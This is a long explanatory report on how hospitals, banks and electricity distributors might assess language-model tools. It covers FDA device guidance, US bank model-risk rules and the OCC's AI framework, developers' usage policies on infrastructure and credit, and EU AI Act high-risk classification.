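Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, software that offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), such software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

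In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find the change a bit confusing because software still fails the third criterion if it gives a specific treatment directive. They also note that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, so a hospital must work out for itself how the criteria apply to a language model.

| Use | Probable status | What could change it |
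|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts a note | Not a device | Recommending treatment without a basis the doctor can review |
| Handover summary that only organises the record | Not a device | Analysing a heart monitor's signal, or issuing a time-critical directive |
| Dose options for a doctor, with checkable reasons | Not a device | Directing the doctor to one dose when others are also appropriate |
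| Insulin instructions for a patient | Device | |

The fourth criterion is hard for language models to meet. The reason a model gives for a dose can be convincing but have little to do with how the model produced the number. A doctor can check a cited guideline and the patient's kidney function, but probably not in the few seconds available on a busy ward.

Whether a tool counts as a medical device is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The scribe at UC Davis would probably not count as one, although 1 in 19 of its rated drafts contained a potentially serious error.

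The FDA is considering an approach that depends more on consequences, which it described in an August discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper rates risk by how independently a function acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on treating poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both functions only provide information.

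The paper is not binding. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by November. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the official in charge wants to turn the work into formal guidance.

### A model that a hospital adapts itself

If a hospital writes its own prompts for a general-purpose model and connects it to patient records, US rules do not clearly settle who must assess the resulting system. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the monitoring, so the agency has apparently not decided. The EU has separate rules.

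In practice, the hospital has to do the assessment. The FDA paper proposes evaluating the final device as configured for use, not the underlying model alone, and only the hospital has that configuration. If the adapted tool counts as a device, the hospital may also take on a manufacturer's legal duties, so it should get advice before using the tool on patients. If the tool is not a device, the FDA will not review it.

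Penda, for example, audited 100 outputs of an early version of its tool, then tested and redesigned the tool with its clinicians. For clinicians without access, it ran the new version in the background and recorded what the tool would have told them, without showing it to them. It also reviewed reports of harm throughout the study.

The audit found no harmful output among the 99 cases it could score, but a true rate of up to 3% would be compatible with that result. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so a 3% rate could mean 30 harmful outputs a day.

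The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, argues strongly for this because monitoring finds failures no trial would predict. Monitoring can find failures that people notice, but if a summary omits an allergy and the patient has a reaction two days later, staff may never connect the two.

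### Comparing the model with present care

Current care is also dangerous. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. If a hospital rejects a helpful tool because the tool sometimes makes mistakes, it accepts the errors the tool would have prevented, and those will not appear in any incident report.

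Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000 if Penda used it for all 400,000. By that estimate, delaying it for another year of tests would let those errors happen. The benefit to patients is less certain. Fewer than 40% of patients responded to follow-up calls. In the AI group, 3.8% reported that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

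A tool can improve care on average even if clinicians trust it too much. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly without suggestions. Based on their results with right and wrong suggestions, the tool would raise their average accuracy if fewer than about 1 in 6 suggestions were wrong.

An average can improve while the worst outcomes become more common. AI Consult's 13% reduction in treatment errors accounts for any new mistakes the tool caused, since the raters judged the care that patients actually received. The figure does not show whether those new mistakes were more serious than the ones the tool prevented. If a dosing tool caused one fatal overdose but prevented 100 errors that would each have meant an extra appointment, it would look excellent on a simple count of errors.

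The evidence on AI scribes lacks a comparison with notes that doctors write themselves. Taylor and colleagues did not make one, so nobody can tell from their study whether a 5.3% rate of serious errors is better or worse than the rate in doctors' own notes. A hospital could have independent clinicians check both kinds of note against recordings of the visits. It should also measure the time saved, which was about 30% of documentation time per visit in the first evaluation at the cardiology clinic.

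The alternative to a language model may also be a simpler tool. Before AI Consult, Penda added automatic reminders based on fixed rules for some common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other improvements were also under way. The reminders covered too few conditions to replace a language model, but a hospital that has neither should probably start with the reminders.

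## Assessing a supplier's model in a bank

US banks have long had written guidance on checking models, whereas hospitals that adapt a language model have to design most of the assessment themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 it joined the Federal Reserve in issuing broader guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. SR 11-7 is no longer in force, though suppliers' older sales material may still refer to it.

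The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, the new text keeps the main parts of the old one, including validation, monitoring and supplier oversight, but puts more emphasis on how much each model matters to the bank.

### What the US guidance covers now

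SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A method for calculating credit scores fits this definition, but a tool that summarizes news probably does not, because it produces no quantitative estimate. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents on the ground that they are novel and changing fast, so even a language model that estimated a borrower's chance of default would fall outside SR 26-2.

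For the models it covers, the guidance divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. A bank should also validate any model it buys, or pay someone outside to do so, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

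In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate that use. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to look at how AI changes the risks a bank already manages, such as credit and compliance, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk.

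Neither document binds banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Ignoring it would still be unwise, because examiners may ask about anything in it and the underlying laws still apply. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that examiners can issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention", only for a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk, and not merely because a bank departs from the framework.

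The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises. Crowell & Moring note that state bank supervisors released their own framework in September. According to unnamed sources in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, all three federal agencies have been asking banks what limits they place on AI systems and how they would shut down autonomous ones.

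### Listing and grading each use

A bank should list its uses of a model separately, because one model can do several jobs with very different consequences. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests recording in testable terms what a system may and may not do, which data it can reach and when a person has to review its output. For example, a tester can check "drafts decisions on personal loans up to $25,000 and sends every draft to a loan officer", but not "supports lending staff". The list should also name the owner, supplier and fallback for each use. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to include AI features inside products they buy, which are easy to overlook if a supplier adds them later.

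The bank then grades the risk of each use. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors examiners may consider, including how easily the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are and how much the system can do without approval. Technical sophistication counts for less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write. Under developers' capability thresholds, the sophisticated model would rank as the riskier of the two.

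Crowell & Moring reproduce the OCC's four tiers, shortened here.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly; hard to reverse; large effect on money or customers | Real-time credit decisions; autonomous payments |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision; a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; research help |
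| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action | General questions from employees; internal productivity tools |

The OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor fixed controls for each tier, so two banks could reasonably grade the same use differently.

### One model that summarises news and drafts credit decisions

Suppose a bank buys access to one language model. Staff use it to summarise 10,000 public news articles a year. The lending department uses it to draft 10,000 personal loan decisions a year, and a loan officer approves or changes each one. If the model gets 1 output in 100 wrong in both jobs, each job produces 100 errors a year.

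The news summaries fit Tier 4. If each wrong one wastes $50 of somebody's time, the errors cost $5,000 a year.

The credit drafts fit Tier 2, as AI-assisted underwriting. Suppose loan officers catch 80 of the 100 wrong drafts. Because of ten of the 20 they miss, the bank lends to people who will not repay, and it loses $12,000 on each loan, or $120,000 a year. Because of the other ten, it refuses people who would have repaid. Those refusals hardly show in the bank's accounts, but ten people go without a loan, and the bank could be breaking the law if most of them belong to one ethnic group.

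Either grade can change without any change to the model. If the bank let the credit drafts take effect immediately, they would become real-time credit decisions and move to Tier 1. If an analyst began pasting news summaries into credit memos, the summaries would belong in Tier 3. Mayer Brown report that the OCC suggests a further review before a use approved for internal research starts to influence decisions. A bank could easily miss this change in use, because the analyst only has to copy and paste.

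The two uses need quite different checks. The figures below are one plausible plan, and the OCC does not require them.

| | News summaries | Credit drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Compare 100 summaries with the articles | Check drafts for 3,000 past applications; run 500 of them five times |
| Errors to look for | Wrong names and figures; invented events | Wrong decisions; invented income; unequal treatment of similar applicants |
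| Independent challenge | Spot check by another team | Credit-risk and legal staff who can stop the launch |
| Limit | No use in credit files | Loans up to $25,000; an officer approves each draft |
| After a supplier's update | Check 20 summaries | Rerun a fixed set of 500 applications |

### Testing on the bank's own cases

If 2 of the 100 summaries were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.2% and 7%, which is imprecise but good enough for a Tier 4 use. If 30 of the 3,000 credit drafts were wrong, the range would be about 0.7% to 1.4%, which would let the bank estimate its losses.

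Past applications are hard to use as tests, though, because the bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the testers only count how often the model agrees with old decisions, a model that repeats the bank's old prejudices will look accurate. Underwriters could instead reassess a sample of the refused cases without seeing the old decision or the model's draft.

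Running 500 applications five times each shows how often the result depends on chance. If the decision changed between runs for 10 of them, about 200 applicants a year would have a decision that could depend on chance. The testers can also change only an applicant's name or postcode and see whether the decision changes.

US lenders also have to give refused applicants the reasons in an adverse action notice. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's grading takes account of whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such a notice. As with a suggested dose, the reason a language model gives may not be the real one. The bank could avoid much of this problem by letting a conventional scoring model decide and using the language model only to put the reasons into plain words, much as the insulin app leaves the dose to a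 fixed algorithm. It could then validate the score under SR 26-2.

### Independent challenge and limits

SR 26-2 uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative AI too, and effective challenge is easy to apply there. In the example, the lending manager is not independent enough to review the model, because they chose the supplier and their bonus depends on faster decisions.

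The loan officers' review is a separate check, and it depends on how much time they have. Ten thousand drafts a year is 40 per working day. One officer spending 12 minutes on each would need a full eight-hour day, while an officer with only two hours could give each draft three minutes. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC wants reviewers to have the information, authority and capacity to reject an output. In the framework, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, the OCC warns against oversight that amounts to "a nominal click".

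The bank also needs limits that software enforces. An AI system can do harm while technically working normally, so the OCC suggests rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically. Staff have to connect these limits to the software they are meant to restrict, which Knight Capital had failed to do.

Monitoring results are hard to interpret. If officers change fewer drafts this month than last, the model may have improved or the officers may be reading less carefully. The bank could find out which by re-checking a random sample of approved drafts. Repayment records are better evidence of the drafts' quality, but they take longer to build up. If it takes two years to see whether a loan was sound and the supplier replaces the model every six months, the model will be four versions newer by the time the bank knows how good the drafts were.

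### Supplier updates and the exit plan

After each update, the bank can rerun its fixed set of 500 applications. Suppose the old and new versions both get 475 right, but 20 drafts that used to be right are now wrong and 20 others have been corrected. Accuracy is unchanged, but 40 decisions have changed, which is 8%, or about 800 applicants a year. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and the bank can estimate how many from its earlier repeat tests. Rerunning a few applications every night would help it catch an update that the supplier did not announce.

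The contract can make the assessment easier. One National Law Review article mentions advance notice of material changes and the right to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a supplier's system. Another adds audit rights, incident reports and terms covering any other AI providers the supplier relies on. A small bank may get few of these terms from a large developer, in which case it should limit the model to uses where an unannounced change would do little harm.

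An exit plan sets out what the bank will do if its supplier fails, raises its prices or releases a worse model. Morrison Foerster reports that, for more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend the system and continue without it. In the example, writing 40 credit decisions a day by hand at an hour each would take five loan officers. If the bank can spare only two, the backlog would grow by 24 applications a day. A second supplier can help, unless it resells the same model. The bank should also keep its prompts, test cases and logs in a format it can use elsewhere.

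### What the bank cannot see

A bank usually cannot inspect a model's training data or change history, and can usually inspect the weights only if the developer has released them. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but says the bank should still understand the design and performance of a model it buys. Where a theoretical check is impractical, the guidance allows other evidence, such as comparisons with other models or measures of how inputs affect outputs. These allowances formally apply to conventional models. The OCC has no fixed list of substitute evidence for language models, so a bank cannot be certain in advance what an examiner will find sufficient.

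A bank's test of a supplier's model can mislead if the bank cannot see what data the model was trained on. If the test includes an old loan to a company that later went bankrupt, the training data may mention the bankruptcy, which would make the model look better at predicting defaults than it is. The bank can avoid this by testing on applications made after the training data end. It can also ask for the supplier's own test results, though these will rarely cover the bank's kind of loan.

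Even an engineer who has the model's weights cannot tell from them why it refused an applicant, so not having them matters less than it might seem. The bank can learn more by comparing the model's draft decisions with those of a conventional scorecard. Comparing them with another language model's decisions is less useful, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

The bank's own dated record of test results is the best substitute for the change history. The bank can at least see everything it added, including its prompts and the documents it supplies. SR 26-2 describes documenting and justifying such adjustments as sound practice, and the bank has no good reason to do less for a language model.

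### The UK's SS1/23 and US guidance on suppliers

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, covers model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle* reports that the statement widened model risk management to include decision-support tools and AI components embedded in workflows. On that reading, the credit-drafting tool would belong in a UK bank's model risk programme. The news summariser is a less clear case, at least until somebody uses its summaries in a decision. In the US, SR 26-2 leaves out the credit-drafting tool, and the OCC's framework covers it through examiners' questions.

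The guidance on third-party relationships that US banking agencies issued jointly in 2023 covers a bank's dealings with its suppliers. A bank needs to manage these dealings as well as validate the model, because a supplier can make a good model worse by changing it without notice. But checks on the supplier can also miss a bad model. National Law Review reports the OCC's view that ordinary service-level agreements and security reviews may not deal adequately with AI. For example, a supplier could keep its service running 99.9% of the time, as promised, while the model drafted poor credit decisions. Even if regulators supervised critical suppliers directly, the bank would still need to run its own tests.

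A bank that operates in both countries could keep one list of models and uses for both. Elena Marova of Moody's, which advises banks on this, argues that separate systems leave blind spots and that banks should keep a single inventory with extra controls for AI.

### The complaint that validation rules do not fit

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 11-7 was built for deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. It adds that although SR 11-7 was called guidance, it was not optional in practice, because the US Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule. The American Bankers Association welcomed the revision of SR 11-7.

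The piece also raises the concern that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it. In June, Stanley (2026) likewise argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to face the risks of generative AI without definitive guidance.

The supervisors conceded part of the complaint by excluding generative AI from SR 26-2. Under the OCC's framework, however, Steptoe reports that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier changes it. The poor fit is therefore a reason to test more often, which some banks may not have wanted. Morrison Foerster adds that banks may have to monitor for rare events that could cause material harm, as well as for average performance.

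The complaint is strongest when applied to conceptual soundness. A statistician can examine each variable in a credit scorecard and ask why it should predict repayment, but no comparable theory connects a language model's weights to a borrower's income. The complaint is much weaker when applied to the other two parts of validation. A bank can compare 3,000 drafts with the right answers without a theory of how the model works, and it can measure randomness by running the same application again.

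Checking 3,000 applications at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which a small bank could not repeat after every update. Staff could instead rerun the model on the same applications automatically and read only the drafts whose decisions had changed. If 40 drafts changed, this would take about 13 hours.

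## What developers' usage policies forbid or require

A bank should check that the developer permits its intended use before spending 1,000 hours testing a model on old loan applications. Developers' usage policies list the uses they forbid and the uses they allow only on certain conditions. An electricity distributor that starts using its model for switching orders instead of customer letters may come under a different rule.

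These policies can also bind people who never signed anything with the developer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who use its model Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of products that integrators build on it. A dispatcher could break Anthropic's rules without knowing that their drafting tool runs on Claude.

### Attacking infrastructure and running it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid using their services to attack systems or infrastructure. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, bans the destruction, compromise or breach of "another's system or property". Anthropic bans facilitating the "destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure" and gives power grids as its first example. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified 17 December, bans content that facilitates disruption to "others' infrastructure or services".

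These bans are aimed at people who use a model to cause harm, so an operator's honest mistake, such as a wrong switching order that disrupts a grid, should not count as a breach. The three companies differ on limits on running infrastructure, which are separate from these bans.

OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists critical infrastructure first among those areas. An earlier version of its *Usage policies*, printed in November 2025, referred to "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's safety or access to essential services. Opening a breaker is clearly an action, whereas under the earlier wording a supplier might have argued that software doing so under an existing plan made no decision.

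Anthropic has separate rules for recommendations about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, and for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval. The hardware rules cover high-voltage circuits, and industrial processes where a fault could injure someone. The new policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*.

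Google's policy bans automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in fields such as healthcare and finance, but it does not mention the operation of infrastructure.

| Developer and date | Banned | Allowed with human review | Allowed with disclosure | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Attacks on others' systems; high-stakes actions without human review | High-stakes actions in infrastructure, medicine, credit and other sensitive areas | None | How thorough the review must be |
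| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Commands for equipment; medical, credit and similar recommendations, if the person affected is also told about the AI | Chatbots that talk to the public | Power grids, except in the ban on attacks |
| Google, 17 December 2024 | Disruption of others' infrastructure or services | Automated decisions that harm individual rights in healthcare, finance and similar fields | None | Running infrastructure |

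Anthropic's rules for direct control do not fit any of the four columns. Nobody has to approve each action, but a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce any safe operating limits, such as those on voltage or pressure.

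### Drafting switching orders under each policy

OpenAI permits the control-room model to draft switching orders if a person reviews each one before it takes effect. Anthropic also permits this, exempting commands that "a qualified person reviews before they are executed on equipment". A qualified person needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. An experienced dispatcher would qualify, but a trainee might not. Google's usage policy doesn't mention drafting and so allows it, but its cloud contract might not.

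None of the three companies specifies how carefully a dispatcher must read a draft. Anthropic requires reviewers to "meaningfully review" recommendations about individuals, but it does not use the word "meaningfully" for equipment commands. If dispatchers approved every draft without reading it, the distributor could still claim the exemption, and Anthropic's rules on stopping equipment and on independent limits would not apply.

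The policies differ most on direct control. OpenAI bans it for high-stakes actions unless it grants an exception. Anthropic appears to allow it on the conditions above, but a reminder in the same part of its policy describes its general standards as prohibiting "actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance". The reminder more plausibly refers only to attacks on infrastructure, because the standards themselves don't ban other uses there, and Anthropic would be unlikely to set safety conditions for high-voltage circuits if it meant to ban operating them. Read literally, though, the reminder would stop a distributor from using Claude to operate anything on its network, so a distributor should get Anthropic's answer in writing before it connects a model to a breaker.

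Anthropic's conditions also suit pump control better than a switching sequence on a power network. If the connection fails after the model has opened a breaker but before anyone has earthed the line, stopping could leave the network short of capacity and the job half done. Neither a stop button nor a backup controller would act in time to protect a crew on a live line.

A distributor can comply with these policies and still run a large risk. If reviewers caught 90% of the 50 wrong drafts a year but the control room had no interlocks, the distributor would satisfy OpenAI's policy and have five harmful events a year. If it had no reviewers but had interlocks that blocked 95% of the wrong drafts, it might meet Anthropic's conditions for direct control and would have 2.5 events a year. Using both barriers, as in the original example, would reduce the number to 0.25, but neither company requires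 both.

Some customer letters may face stricter rules than switching orders. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations includes suspending or terminating essential services. If a model recommended disconnecting a household over an unpaid bill, a qualified person would probably have to review the recommendation, and the distributor would have to tell the household that it had used AI. The distributor would not have to disclose this to the 1,000 homes that lost power because of a wrong switching order, because Anthropic wrote the requirements to protect individuals and a switching order is not a decision about a particular person.

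### Google's cloud contract

A distributor that read only Google's usage policy could miss a stricter rule in Google Cloud's terms. In January 2025, those terms barred customers from using its services for "High Risk Activities" (Google Cloud, 2025). Google Cloud's summary log of later changes lists no removal of that ban. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-written summary from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the version dated 12 October 2026 extends the ban to AI agents.

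ConductAtlas has recorded two definitions of "High Risk Activities" in the terms for Google's mapping products. One covers activities where failure "could lead to death, personal injury, or environmental damage", such as air traffic control and running nuclear plants. Drafting switching orders would probably fit this definition. The other covers only activities where death, serious injury or severe damage would reasonably be expected, and a distributor with good reviewers and interlocks could argue that its use doesn't qualify. The distributor therefore needs to check the definition in its own contract.

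A distributor should also check whether the model is a preview version. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit such products to evaluation and testing, unless Google permits more in writing or has listed an exception. Where the limit applies, the distributor could compare a preview model's drafts with its engineers' orders but could not use the drafts for real work or show them to an outside contractor.

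### Medical and credit uses

If the bank in the earlier example used Claude to draft credit decisions, Anthropic would require a loan officer with the authority to change the drafts to review each one, and would require the bank to tell applicants about the AI. Both requirements apply even when the bank approves the loan. Anthropic waives review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loans. OpenAI requires the review but not the disclosure.

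The bank should not rely on an older legal opinion. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 text instead applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation.

In hospitals, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or a change of dose, and the patient must know that AI was involved. It exempts a model that only applies a fixed formula without judging the individual, so an insulin app like UpDoc could be exempt. It also exempts internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation, which would probably include a handover summary, despite the danger of omissions. OpenAI also requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" when a tool gives people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence.

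### What developers can see and enforce

Developers enforce these policies mainly by monitoring their hosted services. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may issue a warning or limit, suspend or end access. Google combines automated detection with human review and may impose restrictions for repeated violations, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI and Google customers can appeal.

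A developer that monitors its model can see the request and the draft, but usually not what the customer does with them. A request for a switching order looks the same whether a dispatcher reads the draft or software sends it straight to a breaker, yet OpenAI permits the first use and bans the second. Google Cloud may log prompts when its tools detect potential abuse, but a routine request to isolate a feeder would show no sign of it. The developer would probably learn that nobody had reviewed the order only from the distributor or after an accident.

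If the distributor downloads a model's weights and runs the model on its own computers, the developer does not even see the request. The licence may still forbid certain uses, and the developer could sue if it learned of a breach. But it could not monitor the control room or cut off access to the model, so compliance would depend almost entirely on the distributor.

Enforcement can itself cause an outage. The January 2025 terms gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of Google Cloud's acceptable use policy before Google could suspend the service. Google could suspend it immediately if a customer breached the restrictions that include those on high-risk activities. A distributor that misread the definition of these activities could therefore lose its model during a storm, when it would have the most orders to write by hand.

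Neither the three companies' policies nor Google's help page gives an example of a company acting against an operator for how it ran its own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains how the company reviews flagged activity and bans accounts, but it deals with violence. An operator therefore cannot use these documents to judge how strictly the companies would apply their rules to a control room.

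### What large customers can negotiate

The terms for a large customer often differ from the published policy. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners after considering the proposed use and its safeguards, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic's policy provides for tailored restrictions only in contracts with certain government customers, so a private distributor should not count on getting them. At Google, a contract signed offline replaces the standard online terms. Google Cloud (2019) did not include high-risk activities in its use restrictions for US government customers, so the ban on those activities may not have applied to some buyers.

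Large customers do not always get exceptions to usage policies. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute did not concern infrastructure, but it is evidence that at least one developer will risk losing a very large customer to keep a restriction.

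### Caution or a transfer of responsibility

A usage policy can make an operator assess a use it might otherwise have rushed into. Anthropic tells users who connect a model to hardware to consider what could go wrong, how many people it could affect, and how much control they keep over the model. These questions amount to a short deployment assessment, and the requirement for independent limits could change how an engineer designs the system. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson on the 2025 version, treats OpenAI's rules as a reminder to keep experts and human oversight involved, including for business accounts.

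A more sceptical reading is that the policies move responsibility to customers while developers keep selling to the same sectors. Google Cloud's website advertises products for banks, hospitals and telephone networks. It also offers "Physical AI" to help customers train and operate robots, autonomous vehicles and industrial machines, some of which could easily injure people if they failed. Anthropic points out that its policy does not categorically prohibit use by any industry. OpenAI helped fund and analyse the study of its model in Nairobi's clinics.

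A developer can sell to a hospital and still restrict what the hospital does, so these sales do not show that the policies are insincere. The contract terms are better evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the accuracy of what a customer delivers or decides. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud customers must defend Google against third parties' claims over the customers' own applications. If a hospital sued Google over a blackout that began with the distributor's drafting tool, the distributor might have to pay for Google's defence. In the EU, a developer that excludes a use may also change who has legal duties for it.

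The sceptical reading fits drafting better than direct control. A distributor whose dispatchers already approve every order can comply with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies without changing anything, and neither policy requires it to measure how many errors the dispatchers catch. For direct control, the distributor would have to apply to OpenAI for an exception or build the safeguards that Anthropic requires. Only the application to OpenAI would normally lead the developer to examine the distributor's plans and safeguards.

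## Who owes what under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a developer's usage policy can also affect which company has legal duties, because the AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and then supplies it or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A power company that builds and uses its own AI tool is both a provider and a deployer.

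The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent check under one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include some in critical infrastructure. The control-room model could be high-risk only in the second way.

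### Four questions about an infrastructure system

The main guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not adopted one by late November. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats them as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities should also follow.

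For infrastructure, an assessor can work through four questions:

1. Does the system help to manage or operate something on the Annex III list, namely critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity?
2. Has a government designated the operator a "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive?
3. Is the system a safety component?
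4. If so, does the exception in Article 6(3) apply?

The list in the first question doesn't include payment systems or hospitals. A model that made a bank's loan decisions would probably still be high-risk, because Annex III separately covers assessing people's creditworthiness, and a hospital's dosing tool could be high-risk as a medical device. A model that only released payments between banks would probably fall under neither provision.

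According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the second question comes from the draft's chapter on Annex III. The same system would be high-risk at a company designated as a critical entity but not at one without that designation. An operator does not have to tell its suppliers that it is designated, and can ask for a compliant product when it buys. Designation may be a reasonable guide to how many customers a blackout would affect, but it does not reflect the danger to crews, because a power line left live is just as dangerous at a small company.

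### Safety components by purpose and by consequence

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component but kept two separate ways to meet it. A system qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them, whatever the provider intended. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second condition can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

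The European Commission uses two heating products to illustrate what counts as a safety component. One AI system adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance. Even though it is meant to save fuel, it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The other adjusts the heating schedule to the household's habits. It is not a safety component, because a failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. A malfunction has to be more than a theoretical possibility, and inconvenience, minor loss of service and purely financial loss do not count as danger.

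Those explanations come from the chapter on products. The draft seems narrower for infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald report that a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and that the draft excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk, gives these examples among others.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
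|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of likely outages |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; translating between a control centre and drivers | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | |
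| Gas and heating | | Predicting pipeline maintenance; robots that patrol a plant and only detect problems |
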